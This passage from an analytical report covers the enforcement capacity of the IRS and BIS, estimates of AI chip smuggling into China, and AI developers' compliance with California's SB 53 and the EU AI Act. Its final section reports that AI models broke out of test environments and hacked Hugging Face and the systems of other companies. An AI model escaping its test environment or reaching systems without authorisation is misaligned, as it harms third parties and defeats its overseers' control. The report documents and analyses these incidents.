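The second claim is weak evidence for the first. Collections of debts the IRS already knew about made up 87% of enforcement revenue in fiscal 2025. If collections rose by 14% and audit revenue stayed the same, the total would still rise by 12%. Collections had already jumped in fiscal 2024, after the IRS restarted automatic payment notices it had paused during the pandemic. Five months is also too short for better-chosen audits to start, finish and bring in much money.

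Figures for output per employee can mislead in a similar way. The IRS's automated collection unit raised $4.9 million per employee in fiscal 2025, up 88% from the year before. But the IRS counted employees at the end of the year, after many had left, and divided the full year's revenue by the number who remained.

### The 33 audits that changed nothing

The IRS had already tried sophisticated targeting on large partnerships, whose profits are taxed on the partners' own returns. The number of partnerships with at least $10 million in assets rose from 140,577 in tax year 2011 to 334,686 in 2023, while the share the IRS audited fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026).

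In 2021 the IRS set up a programme to audit the largest partnerships. Specialists identified the kinds of transaction they considered risky, and a machine-learning model used these to assess 282,884 returns. The IRS narrowed the results to 1,617 very large partnerships, then to 150 spread across industries, and chose 78 to audit. It added four more because of related transactions, bringing the total to 82.

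By the end of 2025, auditors had closed 36 of these cases, 33 of them (92%) without changing the return. For tax year 2021, 47% of partnership audits overall led to no change.

The partnerships may have complied with the law. They can afford good advisers, who may find legal ways to reduce the partners' tax that an auditor can't correct. But that would be hard to reconcile with the IRS's experience elsewhere. TIGTA cites a study, conducted with the IRS's participation, that found audits of complex partnerships return $20 for each $1 spent, with average corrections eight times as large as in audits of large corporations.

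Poor selection is another explanation, and the one TIGTA leans towards. The model started from what specialists already thought was risky, so it may have missed schemes they hadn't seen. The IRS also ran the model only once, which excluded 2,204 returns that arrived after February 2023. Many of these probably came from partnerships whose accounting year doesn't end in December, so a partnership could have escaped the programme through its choice of accounting year.

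Meanwhile the IRS had promising leads that it didn't follow. In October 2023 it wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets didn't add up or didn't match from one year to the next. Of these, 163 never replied, and the IRS rejected the explanations of another 182. It audited none of them. Two reviewers were supposed to check each reply at the same time, but the IRS was short of staff, so they did it one after the other. The IRS normally has three years to audit a return and avoids starting with less than one year left, so it abandoned the effort in April 2024. A faulty balance sheet doesn't prove that anyone underpaid tax, but these 345 partnerships seem more worth auditing than most.

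The auditors may also have missed violations because they lacked the skill to find them. Large partnerships can have many layers and hundreds of thousands of partners, and the IRS had found that examiners often consulted its specialists late or not at all. The new programme brought the specialists in before the audit began, which should have helped. But the IRS's random audits seem to have missed violations at large private companies too.

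The 46 cases that were still open or unassigned complicate all three explanations. An audit that finds nothing can close quickly, while one that finds a large violation takes longer because it leads to more questions and then a dispute. If every remaining case ended in a correction, the share that changed nothing would fall to 40%, slightly better than for partnerships in general. If the remaining cases followed the general rate, it would be about 67%. The 92% figure therefore probably makes the programme look worse than it is, though the programme is still hard to see as a success.

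Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, concludes that the IRS can identify problems but lacks the capacity to pursue them. That conclusion fits the abandoned letters better than the 33 closed audits. The IRS did staff those audits, and it still can't tell whether the partnerships were honest. Having a stronger team re-audit a few of them would help settle the question.

### The agency that enforces chip controls

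The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for exports of advanced chips and investigates violations. Its budget is $235 million for fiscal 2026, and it has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027 (Easterling 2026, *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027*). The request would pay for 290 more enforcement agents, 38 engineers to help decide what needs a licence and testify in cases, and 40 officers abroad to check where exported goods end up.

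*Export Controls* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 247 funded enforcement positions at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in fiscal 2024, including analysts as well as agents. That was 44% more than in 2013. Positions in the branch that handles licences had risen only from 217 to 218, although BIS had taken on new controls on Russia, China and firearms.

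BIS as a whole gained 182 positions over the period, but 104 of them went to a new office that protects American communications networks and does not enforce export controls. About 9% of all BIS positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.

GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce. BIS had drawn one up in 2016 but stopped mentioning it in budget requests after 2017. BIS officials couldn't tell GAO whether anyone had used it since, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

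Peters (2026), the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February that BIS's resources were "spread thin" and that violators exploited its limited staff. He also argued that enforcement pays for itself. Export enforcement received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and produced $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, or about $3.20 for each $1 of funding.

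Peters was asking for money, and the ratio is less impressive than it looks because a few cases can dominate the total. BIS's $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials in February 2026 was larger than the agency's budget for the year. The ratio is also an average, so it can't show how much an additional agent would bring in. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* puts the cost of 290 agents and 23 support specialists at nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 per person.

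Fines are a poor measure of BIS's success because its job is to keep chips away from certain users, not to raise revenue as a tax authority does. If Congress judges BIS by the fines it collects, the agency has a reason to pursue large companies that can pay and neglect smugglers' shell companies that have no money.

Congress gave BIS more money for 2026. If it also grants the 2027 request, the IRS's experience suggests that results will lag well behind hiring. When an agency doubles its agents in a year, half of them are new and need training before they can trace a shipment through several countries.

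### How many inspectors five developers need

The IRS unit responsible for partnerships and similar businesses had 1,079 employees in January 2025, or one for every 310 large partnerships. It lost more than a fifth of them that year, which left nearly 400 large partnerships for each employee. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to oversee, because there are roughly five frontier developers.

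METR's 11-week study of Anthropic took around 0.6 person-years, which gives a rough idea of the staff a regulator would need. If a regulator carried out ten studies of that size a year at each of five developers, covering matters such as training compute, safety tests, incidents and security, it would need 30 inspectors, or six per developer. If developers were less cooperative than Anthropic and each study took three times as long, it would need 90, about a third of the number of extra agents that BIS wants.

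A regulator's total headcount is a poor guide to its strength. The California Attorney General enforces SB 53 alongside many other state laws, so the size of the whole office reveals little about how many of its staff could check a developer's safety report. The same applies to New York's Department of Financial Services, whose new AI office has no enforcement record yet. For the EU's AI Office and CAISI, the American testing centre, the useful figure is how many technical staff can work on each developer, excluding those who write guidance or work on other programmes.

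The number of regulatory staff per developer can also mislead if developers keep growing. One company may release a dozen models a year, run thousands of safety tests and use several contractors. The regulator's workload depends on these activities, so it can double even if the number of companies stays the same.

Small teams are also vulnerable to departures. If three people at a regulator know how to reconstruct a training run from computer logs, and one leaves for a developer, the regulator loses a third of that capacity. It took a government-wide programme of job cuts for the IRS to lose the same share of its revenue agents.

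The pay gap makes such departures likely, though closing it would cost little compared with what developers earn. Suppose a specialist could earn €1 million a year at a developer and €200,000 at the regulator. Matching the developer's offer for 30 inspectors would cost another €24 million a year. The 0.05% levy that could pay for outside assessors would raise about twice as much. The harder problem may be political, since few governments would agree to pay inspectors several times as much as ministers.

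The regulator also needs lawyers, and more of them if its fines are large, because large fines give companies more reason to spend money on legal defence as well as on concealment. If a legislature raises the maximum fine without raising the regulator's legal budget, the regulator may settle for much less.

### What happens when the staff run out

A shortage of staff has opposite effects under different kinds of rule. If developers only have to report, an overworked regulator leaves the reports unread, and the developers don't have to wait. For example, a partnership that ignored its letter from the IRS ended up no worse off than one that spent money on answering. Developers would likewise learn that they could ignore an AI regulator that asks more questions than it can follow up.

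If developers need permission to release a model, a shortage of staff at the regulator delays their releases, so they have a reason to want it better funded. They would lose that reason if the law approved models automatically after a deadline. Understaffing would then benefit developers again, and a legislator could weaken the rule by cutting the regulator's budget, without amending the law.

US law still requires business partners to pay tax, but their chance of being audited has almost disappeared. The IRS used up its extra enforcement funding at the end of 2025. The administration then proposed cutting the agency's enforcement budget from nearly $5 billion to $4.1 billion for fiscal 2027, and a House bill would cut it to $3.6 billion.

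Funding an AI regulator from a levy on developers would protect it from yearly budget fights. But a levy wouldn't have prevented most of the IRS's staff losses in 2025, because they followed from presidential orders to shrink the workforce. In a single round of such cuts, a regulator with 30 inspectors could lose its ability to check any developer, and rebuilding that ability would take much longer than the few months that now separate model generations.

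## Court cases and estimates of AI chip diversion

US export controls on advanced chips are the only kind of AI rule that has been in force long enough to show large-scale evasion. By the best available estimate, smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI compute there. The true figure could be less than half that or more than double. Nearly all the evidence concerns buyers whom the law barred from getting the chips, so it is a limited guide to how developers who are free to comply would behave.

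### How the controls changed

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS, the export control agency, requires a licence to send China advanced chips or computers containing them |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits and extends them to companies with headquarters in China, even when they buy abroad |
| January 2025 | BIS issues a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule; in May the new administration says it won't enforce it |
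| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case, where it had presumed refusal |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts large-scale renting of chips to Chinese companies, and requires licences for chips sent to five countries with a high risk of diversion |

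The H20 was a case of legal avoidance. Nvidia built the chip to fall just inside the limits, and China bought almost $18 billion worth before the April 2025 restriction, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The US government weakened its own export rule by licensing sales of the H200 to China. By March 2026, Nvidia was starting up production of H200s for Chinese customers (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. Smugglers had been moving H200s before the change, so any fall in H200 smuggling since then could be due to the new licences rather than better enforcement.

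### The Texas network

The firmest evidence comes from guilty pleas in Texas. In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. Prosecutors have charged two other businessmen, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, whose cases were still pending in January 2026.

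The intermediaries in this network were small technology companies, a logistics firm and, allegedly, buyers who let their names be used on the orders. The paperwork failed as a check because it allegedly misdescribed both the goods and their recipients.

The $160 million includes attempted diversions. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of the network's chips as having reached China. At about $30,000 each, they would be worth about $53 million, a third of the $160 million.

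### The Supermicro servers

A far larger case has yet to go to trial. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men over servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian manufacturer. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and passed many of them on to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). They quantify the diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China. News reports often describe the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled, but prosecutors do not allege that.

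The manufacturer required documents showing who would use the servers, but the ones it received were allegedly false. When it inspected the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, the real servers had allegedly been replaced with non-working replicas. Prosecutors say replicas were also set up to deceive inspectors from the Commerce Department. An inspection that only confirms the number of boxes is weak evidence of where the chips are.

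Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive. Sun pleaded guilty in October, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says the defendants acted against its policies.

### Megaspeed

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it.

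*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how Megaspeed qualified to buy AI chips. In October 2023, BIS blocked sales to companies headquartered in China. Three weeks later, a holding company owned by Alice Huang, who went on to run Megaspeed, transferred ownership of Megaspeed to a newly created Singaporean firm. Four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, Singaporean. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it soon had billions in financing and a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba to be its main customer.

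US officials say they have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Officials also inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police in June 2025, according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (CNA, 2026). The Justice Department then took over. In a less flattering account that could also be true, the New York Times had reported that the Commerce Department halted its own inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*).

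On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the Supermicro case. In its announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the defendants had diverted servers "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers". This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

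The server maker had put Megaspeed on hold in February 2025 because Megaspeed couldn't pass its compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly arranged for a Japanese company to order more than 1,000 servers instead. If that is true, the check correctly identified a risky customer but still failed because it applied only to the company named on the order.

Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that Shao faces up to 30 years in prison but is a fugitive. Prosecutors have charged neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal inquiry.

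### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, five days before the new charges. The Justice Department says it has no evidence that he broke the law.

Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said that Nvidia had followed the rules and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia dropped Megaspeed because it got the impression during inspections that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Huang still believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He argued that leaks probably happen several sales down the chain, where Nvidia has little control, and described new software that helps to locate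 chips.

Senators of both parties were unconvinced. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and investors about diversion and asked "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, questioned whether companies could handle such technology "without perpetual oversight". McGuire complains that the hearing's main purpose was to find out how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies, and that Huang could not or would not say.

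Nvidia's defence depends on what it believed about its customers. That is a weak standard, because a seller earns money on every order and has less to answer for if it asks fewer questions. McGuire sees a "massive compliance failure" whether or not Nvidia knew anything. This seems right if the account of Megaspeed's finances is accurate, since Nvidia should have asked questions before selling billions of dollars' worth of chips to a cloud company with almost no money and no experience.

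### Why court cases undercount smuggling

Prosecutors can charge only the smuggling they find, and they are slow to make it public. Gerut quotes a defence lawyer saying that most investigations take years, so current ones may not lead to charges for several more years. Prosecutors also tend to name the quantities they can prove. Some suspects and records are in China, and Epoch AI points out that selling the restricted chips isn't illegal there.

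Court cases can also overstate smuggling, because prosecutors charge people for attempts. In another case, three men allegedly tried to order 750 servers for $170 million through buyers in Thailand. A seller's compliance checks stopped that order, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. Estimates of the number of chips in China should therefore exclude those servers.

Researchers can find diversion in public records without waiting for prosecutors. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

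Together these finds come to about $15 million, or 0.6% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its counts almost certainly understate the problem, since it included only chips that the documents named. The records are good evidence that restricted chips still reach Chinese institutions, some with ties to the defence industry, but they are almost no use for estimating the total, because careful smugglers don't name the chips in their documents.

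### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways and combines the results. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

The first method starts with publicly alleged diversions, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

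The second method multiplies the estimated number of black-market sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each one sells, which could be anywhere from a couple of hundred to 12,000 a year. It allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the H20 ban pushed up demand and the Financial Times reported over $1 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch AI then adds an amount for buyers who don't use these sellers, which gives a median estimate of 700,000.

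The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It covers only chips that physically entered China, so it leaves out any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The most important assumption in the first method is the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, with a range from 10% to either 60% or 80% (its report gives both upper bounds). Suppose that, after the discounts, 130,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversion were real.

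| Share of smuggling that came to light | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 50% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 |

The 25% guess is based partly on research on tax evasion and somewhat on research on corporate fraud. It would therefore be circular to cite Epoch AI's total as independent proof that chip smugglers are as hard to catch as tax evaders.

The Supermicro case and the missing Megaspeed chips account for about 89% of the alleged diversions, and no court has ruled on either. Epoch AI treated the two as separate in April 2026, but prosecutors now allege that Liaw was also procuring servers for Megaspeed, so some chips might appear in both figures.

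Two earlier estimates are close to Epoch AI's, but the three are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI borrowed much of the think tank's model of the black market.

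Even so, the evidence of a large trade is strong. Journalists found dozens of sellers in China, some of whom described orders for hundreds or thousands of chips. The dispute is over the size of the trade. The low end of Epoch AI's range implies that smuggling supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute, and the high end implies more than half.

### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia. Until recently this was generally legal, with some restrictions on users and uses, so it was regulatory arbitrage rather than evasion. Renting may also have suited Chinese developers better than smuggling, since the chips could stay in a modern data centre with the manufacturer's support.

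The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will rent a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. It also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is ultimately American.

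"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles (details in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). An H100 scores about 15,800, so 12 million units is roughly 760 H100s. At realistic speeds, that many chips would need just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rule should therefore prevent a Chinese developer from renting enough chips at one site for a frontier training run, while still allowing smaller jobs.

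BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, but a customer who rents from several unconnected sites could stay below the threshold at each. This matters more for running finished models than for training, which needs chips that communicate quickly.

Data centres that already rent above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Those that continue without one may lose access to American chips. The threat works much like FATCA's threat to foreign banks. BIS also warns of import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

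It is less clear whether past rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster, a law firm whose clients include companies the rule affects, says that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements were lawful. If BIS pursued these assertions, some rentals that had been called avoidance could turn out to have been violations.

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The November rule doesn't depend on that bill, because it attaches conditions to chip exports. But a later administration could withdraw the rule, as this one abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. McGuire expects Congress to pass three other export control measures by the end of the year, including one that would keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months.

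McGuire also points out that the controls still don't prohibit sales to Chinese companies inside the United States, so American suppliers can sell without a licence to Aivres, the US affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Aivres had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers.

### The resemblance to offshore tax evasion

Chip smuggling and offshore tax evasion both rely on shell companies. Chip sellers looked only at Megaspeed's nominal owner, just as banks had looked only at the nominal owner of the dentist's Panamanian company. C4ADS still describes Megaspeed's true ownership as opaque and possibly linked to China.

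Intermediaries also profit in both cases. A chip seller has more to lose than a bank does from turning a customer away, because a single buyer might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Liaw ran business development and allegedly thanked Shao by text for bringing "big business".

Evidence from chip diversion cases is mixed on whether large conspiracies expose themselves. Prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme involved executives at two companies, several brokers, a shipping firm and thousands of replica servers. Many people must have known about it, but it came to light only after the buyer had ordered $2.5 billion of hardware. Some participants were outside the United States and had no obvious reason to inform on the others.

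Chips should still be easier to control than money because they are physical and each has a serial number. One company designs most of the restricted chips, so it could in principle trace or refuse sales, which no bank could do for the whole financial system.

The attitude of the destination country matters more. Denmark has good reason to act on a bank report about a Danish evader, but China wants the chips, so it has little reason to help the United States find them or hand over the people who brought them in. Countries the chips pass through can be more helpful. Singapore joined the June 2025 inspection and has been investigating suspected false declarations at Megaspeed since February 2025.

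### Whether the controls still worked

The controls had some effect despite smuggling on this scale. Resellers in China can charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so the controls worked like a tax on smuggled chips. Nvidia also refuses to service diverted systems, which makes them riskier to depend on. Some smuggling attempts fail, as the Thai orders allegedly did, and law enforcement in Florida stopped a shipment of 50 H200s.

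Legal chips were expensive too. China's $18 billion of H20s had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, which works out to roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, or $36,000 if resellers doubled the price. This comparison understates the H20's value because it leaves out the chip's large memory, but buyers who needed raw speed had a strong reason to prefer smuggled chips.

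The controls probably also limited how much AI compute China acquired. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI compute, similar to the share held by the American developer xAI at the time. If that was a third of China's total, China had about 9% of the world's AI compute. China would surely have bought more in an open market, although how much more is unknown, and its own limits on H20 imports account for some of the shortage.

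Fines are unlikely to stop the trade. The maximum civil penalty for a large deal is twice its value. A smuggler who resells $1 million of chips at a markup of 50% to 100% makes $500,000 to $1 million before costs. With a 25% chance of paying a $2 million fine, the expected penalty is $500,000, so smuggling at least breaks even. The real chance of paying is lower, because 25% is Epoch AI's guess at how much smuggling comes to light, and many of those cases end without a fine. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people American authorities can arrest.

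### Barred buyers and regulated developers

The share of China's compute that smugglers supplied is a poor guide to how often OpenAI or Google would lie about a training run. A Chinese company can't get Blackwell chips in China by complying with the rules, whereas an American developer can meet nearly all its current duties by filing forms and publishing safety reports, at a trivial cost relative to its revenue. The American developer also has a known address, executives within reach of American courts and a business that depends on staying in good standing. The smuggling share would be a better guide if a law prohibited developers from training a model they badly wanted, because they too would then be unable to get what they wanted by complying.

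The companies that sold the hardware are a closer comparison to AI developers than smugglers are, since they were rich, American and able to comply. Some large firms in the wider chip industry have broken export rules anyway. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, admitted in a plea agreement that its employees had transferred restricted technology to a Chinese university with suspected links to nuclear weapons research. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million to settle a case over $126 million of equipment that it had shipped to China through a Korean subsidiary. In both cases the violation took place inside an ordinary business relationship, as an AI developer's probably would.

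## How AI developers have responded to oversight so far

The laws governing AI developers are much newer than those governing chip sellers, so developers have had less time to break them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU's AI Office could not penalise developers under the AI Act until that August. No authority has announced a fine against a developer under either law. The absence of fines is weak evidence of compliance, because most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own documents and incident disclosures.

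### Who signed the EU's code of practice

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's voluntary code. By August 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign, and no Chinese developer is on the list.

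Developers can decline to sign the EU's code of practice without violating the AI Act, because the code is just one way to show compliance. The Act binds Meta, which declined, as much as OpenAI, which signed. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A developer therefore has good reason to sign even if it plans to do the minimum.

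### What a watchdog found in California

SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety frameworks and requires them to follow what they write. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework to comply with the law. OpenAI at first relied on its existing Preparedness Framework. Companies post these documents on their websites, so anyone can compare a developer's promises with what it publishes about each model. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has used such comparisons to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.

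The first accusation came in February, when a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated California's new AI safety law after it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's framework required special safeguards, against risks such as deception and sabotage, for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI put the new model in that category but apparently released it without the safeguards. OpenAI disputes that it violated the law.

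The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not. But it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on proxy tests. It explained its reading in the safety report released with the model, although it could have clarified the framework beforehand. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

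This is much like the legal positions that rich taxpayers pay lawyers to devise. OpenAI didn't have to hide anything, and a regulator would have to win an argument about what the framework meant. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The second accusation looks harder to answer. In May OpenAI promised, in its new Frontier Governance Framework, to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

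OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and said its older framework remained the foundation of its safety work. It assessed the models under that framework, but according to the Midas Project, the framework doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, and an investigator could check by asking for them.

If each of the three releases were one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

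A watchdog that relies on public documents can tell when a developer has left out a risk tier, but not whether the tiers it reports are accurate. A developer that filled in every tier dishonestly would therefore look better than OpenAI. For the same reason, the lack of similar accusations against other developers is only weak evidence that they comply.

### Models that escaped their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed the cases of unauthorised access it had found in its own test records. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

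Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under that law, a developer generally has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI could therefore comply with the reporting rule even while its models hacked another company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed SB 1047, his earlier and stronger bill.

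California turned to laws other than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance law is far older than SB 53, and a company can't escape it by staying below a reporting threshold. But no court has ruled on the claims, and judges may not accept that public nuisance applies to AI testing.

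On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions. Some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright. The Commission contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

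Those missing summaries are the broadest sign of non-compliance so far. They suggest that some companies acted as if the duty didn't apply during the year before enforcement began.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can ask again and then fine it. A Commission spokesman had warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

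The AI Act may not cover these incidents. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that its research exemption covers testing, and both companies' models got out during tests. If the lawyers are right, the developers were exempt without doing anything to avoid the rule. The gap resembles the one for models that a company uses only internally.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post (Gao [高], 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so the complaint may be about timing. The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers, which would give it at least one source that the company doesn't control.

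The office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR's study of Anthropic implied that about 30 inspectors could cover five cooperative developers. The unit is therefore big enough to examine the leading developers closely, but probably too small to also examine the dozens of other models above the EU's threshold.

| Developer | EU code | Main allegation or inquiry | Company's response | Result by early December 2026 |
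|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | SB 53 accusations; EU inquiry; California lawsuit | Says it complies with SB 53; gave the EU documents | No fine; lawsuit pending |
| Anthropic | Signed | EU inquiry | Gave the EU documents | No fine; inquiry open |
| Google | Signed | Gemini model entered three companies' systems | Disclosed the incident | No fine |
| xAI | Signed safety chapter only | None prominent | | No fine |
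| Meta | Declined | None prominent | | No fine |

The empty cells may be empty because watchdogs and journalists looked elsewhere. Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*), but he has sued only OpenAI.

### The order of 12 June

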